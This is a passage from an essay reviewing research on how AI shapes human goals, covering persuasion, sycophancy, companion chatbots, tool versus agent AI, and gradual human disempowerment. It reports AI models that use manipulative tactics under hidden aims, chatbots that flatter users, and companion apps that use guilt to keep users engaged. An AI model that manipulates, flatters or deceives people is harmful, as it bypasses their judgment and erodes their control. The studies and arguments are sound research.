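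One conversation therefore probably won't change someone's politics for long, but the experiments don't show how consulting the same assistant every day affects a person. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers. People outside a study can end the chat, and a friend or a family doctor might persuade them more than a champion debater would.

### Telling persuasion from manipulation

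People can change their goals without losing control of them. Suppose a hospital manager plans to buy a scanner, and an AI shows her that her patients wait longest for blood tests. If the figures are right and she can check them, she may end up with a better goal that is still her own. If the AI invents the figures or exploits her fear of looking foolish in front of the board, it has bypassed her judgment.

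*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation by how each influences a person. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and leaves the person free to reject them. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. On this definition, attempting to manipulate someone is wrong even if the attempt fails, and whether it also leads to a harmful decision is a separate question.

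Their experiments involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, who considered questions about public policy, finance or health. Two groups interacted with an AI model that had a hidden aim of promoting one option. For one group, the researchers instructed the model to use particular manipulative tactics. For the other, they instructed it not to invent facts or deceive anyone. A third group read cards that favoured one side. The researchers counted manipulative tactics in the AI's messages and separately measured how far people changed their beliefs and whether they would commit money.

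The number of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much people changed, so a developer can't judge a model's danger just by counting its manipulative messages. Measuring changed minds isn't enough either, because a good argument in the same conversation may have persuaded someone.

A study could show more clearly whether people changed their minds for good reasons or were misled. It would randomly vary whether the AI's claims are true, then reveal the AI's hidden aim and correct its errors. People who had good reasons should mostly keep their new view, while people misled by false claims should often drop it. Some misled people might still keep it, since Swedish voters in the choice-blindness experiment defended answers they had never given.

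Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that many people would need those corrections. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up (correlation 0.05). They may have reasoned sensibly from what they heard, but they couldn't tell which claims were true.

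### Chatbots that agree too much

AI can also strengthen someone's commitment to a goal they ought to reconsider. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. When the models were given 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, they sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases.

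In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with either a flattering chatbot or a franker one. Those who talked to the flattering one rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted it more and were keener to use it again, which gives companies a reason to keep chatbots flattering.

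*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a more reassuring result. Its 1,500 participants made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the person's leaning than one that didn't. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together than those who had no chatbot, by 0.22 standard deviations. On tasks with a correct answer, their accuracy improved by 0.12.

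The chatbot brought people closer together, probably because even a biased adviser mentions things that a person hasn't considered. Of the 249 researchers who tried to forecast the result, 82 per cent had expected the chatbot to push people further apart. When Conlon and Schwardmann made it more flattering, it brought people together less, and participants found it less useful and less enjoyable.

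The two studies are compatible. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with a frank one, so they showed that flattery does harm, but not that people would have done better with no advice. The subject may also matter, because a chatbot can add useful facts about investing but has only one side's account of a quarrel.

Flattery can also mislead someone who reasons well. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule with help from a chatbot. Its default replies made them more confident but brought them no closer to the truth. Suppose the rule is "any rising numbers" and the user guesses "even numbers that go up by two." If the chatbot offers 8, 10, 12, which fits both rules, the user feels surer of the wrong one. The sequence 3, 4, 9 would have exposed the mistake.

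Warning users about flattery may help. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) found that simulated users who knew a chatbot might flatter them were much less likely to become convinced of something false, though some still did. These users updated their beliefs perfectly, so the result is only a rough guide to how people would respond to a warning.

### Companion chatbots and Musk's prediction

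Companion chatbots could more directly influence what people want by offering them a relationship. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user or avoid one. About 2,000 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and another 1,500 had only one conversation.

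At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4 points. People were also about 6 points sadder when conversations with these versions ended, and this sadness grew over the month. They felt less understood as time went on, and the month of conversations brought no clear psychological benefit. Yet they became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, which suggests that people can come to want something more while liking it less.

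Other findings are mixed. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting with a companion or playing word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. The paper also describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which used emotional manipulation, such as guilt, to keep users talking longer when they said goodbye. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companion use to less contact with other people and, as a result, lower well-being, but unhappy or isolated people may also be more likely to seek out a companion.

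Elon Musk made a much stronger prediction, quoted in Futurism, that AI is "obviously gonna one-shot the human limbic system". "One-shot" is gaming slang for defeating an opponent with a single blow. He also predicted that AI would raise the birth rate, adding "we're gonna program it that way."

The experiments did not show a sudden, overwhelming effect. The relationship-seeking versions appealed to people most at first and less as the weeks passed, while attachment to them grew gradually. Most of the effects were modest, and the warmest version was less appealing than a moderately warm one. Political persuasion worked mainly through factual claims, so it is poor evidence that AI can overwhelm an innate drive. But averages can hide severe harm to a few people, and Kirk and colleagues used a model much weaker than the latest ones.

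Musk's remark about programming matters more for human direction because it describes a company deciding how many children its users should want. A company with hundreds of millions of users could change a society by influencing each of them only slightly.

### Why agents may replace tools

People could try to stay in charge by using AI only for advice. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, gave Google Maps as an example of such a "tool AI". It works out and displays a route, and the driver decides whether to follow it. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that AI agents, which act on their own, will outcompete tool AIs.

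His economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the remaining parts take up most of the time. Suppose a hospital's software takes 30 minutes to analyse a scan and a doctor takes another 30 to check the result. (The numbers are invented.)

| | With the doctor | Without the doctor | Speed gained by removing her |
|---|---|---|---|
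| Original software | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 2 times |
| Software ten times as fast | 33 minutes | 3 minutes | 11 times |

The doctor works as well as before, but better software has made it far more expensive to keep her. Gwern's own example is high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares in fractions of a second. A firm that waited for a person to approve each trade would lose to its rivals, so programs trade without approval, and when one goes wrong, people struggle to intervene before the losses mount.

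Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to examine, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to run next. An agent can also limit itself to giving advice, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool, provided it has learned when not to act. This argument is weaker than the economic one, because current agents get much of their ability from language models trained to predict text that people had already written.

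The market has moved toward agents, as Gwern expected. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that AI companies are trying to build agents because customers want them. This can weaken oversight. At the software company that set out to double its output, people ended up reviewing a smaller share of the code changes.

People can still direct an AI system that they oversee less closely. A trading program that nobody watches may make trades for its owner's profit. Gwern explains why people might stop checking each action, but the argument doesn't show that they would stop choosing the goals.

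### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of the goals as well, even if every AI system did what its owner asked. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy.
2. These institutions also serve people because they need them. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and customs need people to pass them on.
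3. AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute in most of these roles, and firms and states that keep using people fall behind those that don't.
4. People then lose much of their power to steer. A strike does little damage to a firm that can replace the strikers with software.
5. Losses in one area spread to others. Companies that grow rich from AI can lobby governments and shape public opinion.
6. Eventually people can't command enough resources to change what happens, and perhaps not enough to live on.

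The second step has good historical support. Wages and other payments for work have made up about 60 per cent of the US economy for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues also point to countries that depend mainly on oil money, whose governments need less from their citizens and often give them less say. Norway is an exception, as it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But even an oil-rich government needs officials and police officers, who can refuse orders, and AI might replace them too.

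Paying everyone an income from taxes on AI profits would prevent poverty, but people would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people are richer than ever but have little influence over what the economy produces. They would be well served, like the baby in Hinton's comparison, but not in control.

The third and sixth steps are less certain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. People who are losing their jobs might interrupt that progress by voting for limits on AI while their votes still count, or by going on strike while firms still need some of them. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people may not act together in time, since each firm and country has a reason to carry on. They also say that nobody has a concrete,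 plausible plan for stopping the process.

### Laws, earlier machines and help from AI

Both arguments rely on incentives that laws can change. If a hospital had to pay for every injury its unsupervised software caused, the doctor's 30 minutes might cost less than the expected compensation. A law that applied to every hospital would also stop careless ones from undercutting careful ones. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, though he thinks the pressure to adopt them will remain. Rival armies will probably find that pressure hardest to resist, because no court can make them all follow the same rule.

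People can also keep their rights after the economy stops needing their work. Pensioners no longer work, for example, but politicians still compete for their votes. This is encouraging, but pensioners live among human workers and officials, so their position doesn't show what would happen if almost nobody's work were needed.

Customers may reward human direction too, for example by paying more for a clinic where a doctor makes the final decision. But they won't always choose the product that is best for their judgment. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study preferred the flattering chatbot to the frank one, although those in Conlon and Schwardmann's study didn't want even more flattery.

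Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may differ from earlier automation, which left people in charge. Tractors and computers replaced a great deal of work, but only in narrow tasks, and people found other jobs and kept their share of income. AI may eventually compete with people at nearly all mental work. In their simplified model, wages rise while some tasks still need people, then collapse before automation is complete. If that model is right, good wages in the next few years won't show whether people will stay in charge.

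AI may also help people reason and act together. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants made more accurate decisions with a chatbot, even though it was biased towards their first thoughts. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024) used a language model to draft statements that members of a group could agree on. Participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators, and the groups ended up less divided. Groups that find common ground quickly might also agree sooner on limits for AI. But a company that supplies an AI mediator could make it favour some compromises over others, so groups would need a way to check it.

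### Who gets the amplifier

If only a few firms or states control the best systems, AI could amplify their thinking and leave everyone else easier to influence. Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways this could happen with persuasion: rich campaigns might be able to afford better AI than their opponents, or both sides might have the same AI but its developer could decide which positions it would argue for. But if persuasive AI is cheap, it could also give a small charity an advocate as skilled as a large one's.

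Yann LeCun argues for open models, which anyone can download and adapt. He told TIME in 2024 that AI assistants will one day supply people's entire "information diet", and that the world can't depend on one company's closed system for it. He thinks that people with different languages and values should help train the assistants, much as volunteers write Wikipedia. An open model would give a hospital more control over its software, because the supplier couldn't change it overnight.

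TIME's interviewer objected that open models also reach people who would misuse them, which is especially dangerous if attack is easier than defence. LeCun cited a RAND report that found AI at the time did not make it easier to plan a biological attack. He accepted that future systems are "a different story", but argued that openness would speed up progress and keep well-meaning people ahead.

Openness alone doesn't give defenders an advantage, since attackers can download the same model on the same day. Defenders would need something else, such as more computing power, and large firms and governments have the most of that. A charity with a free model and a few computers couldn't hold as many conversations as a campaign that can rent a data centre.

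Open models would also do little to stop competition from pushing people out of decisions. If every hospital could download the same fast agent, each would have a reason to remove the doctor's 30-minute check, because keeping it would make the hospital slower than those that removed it.
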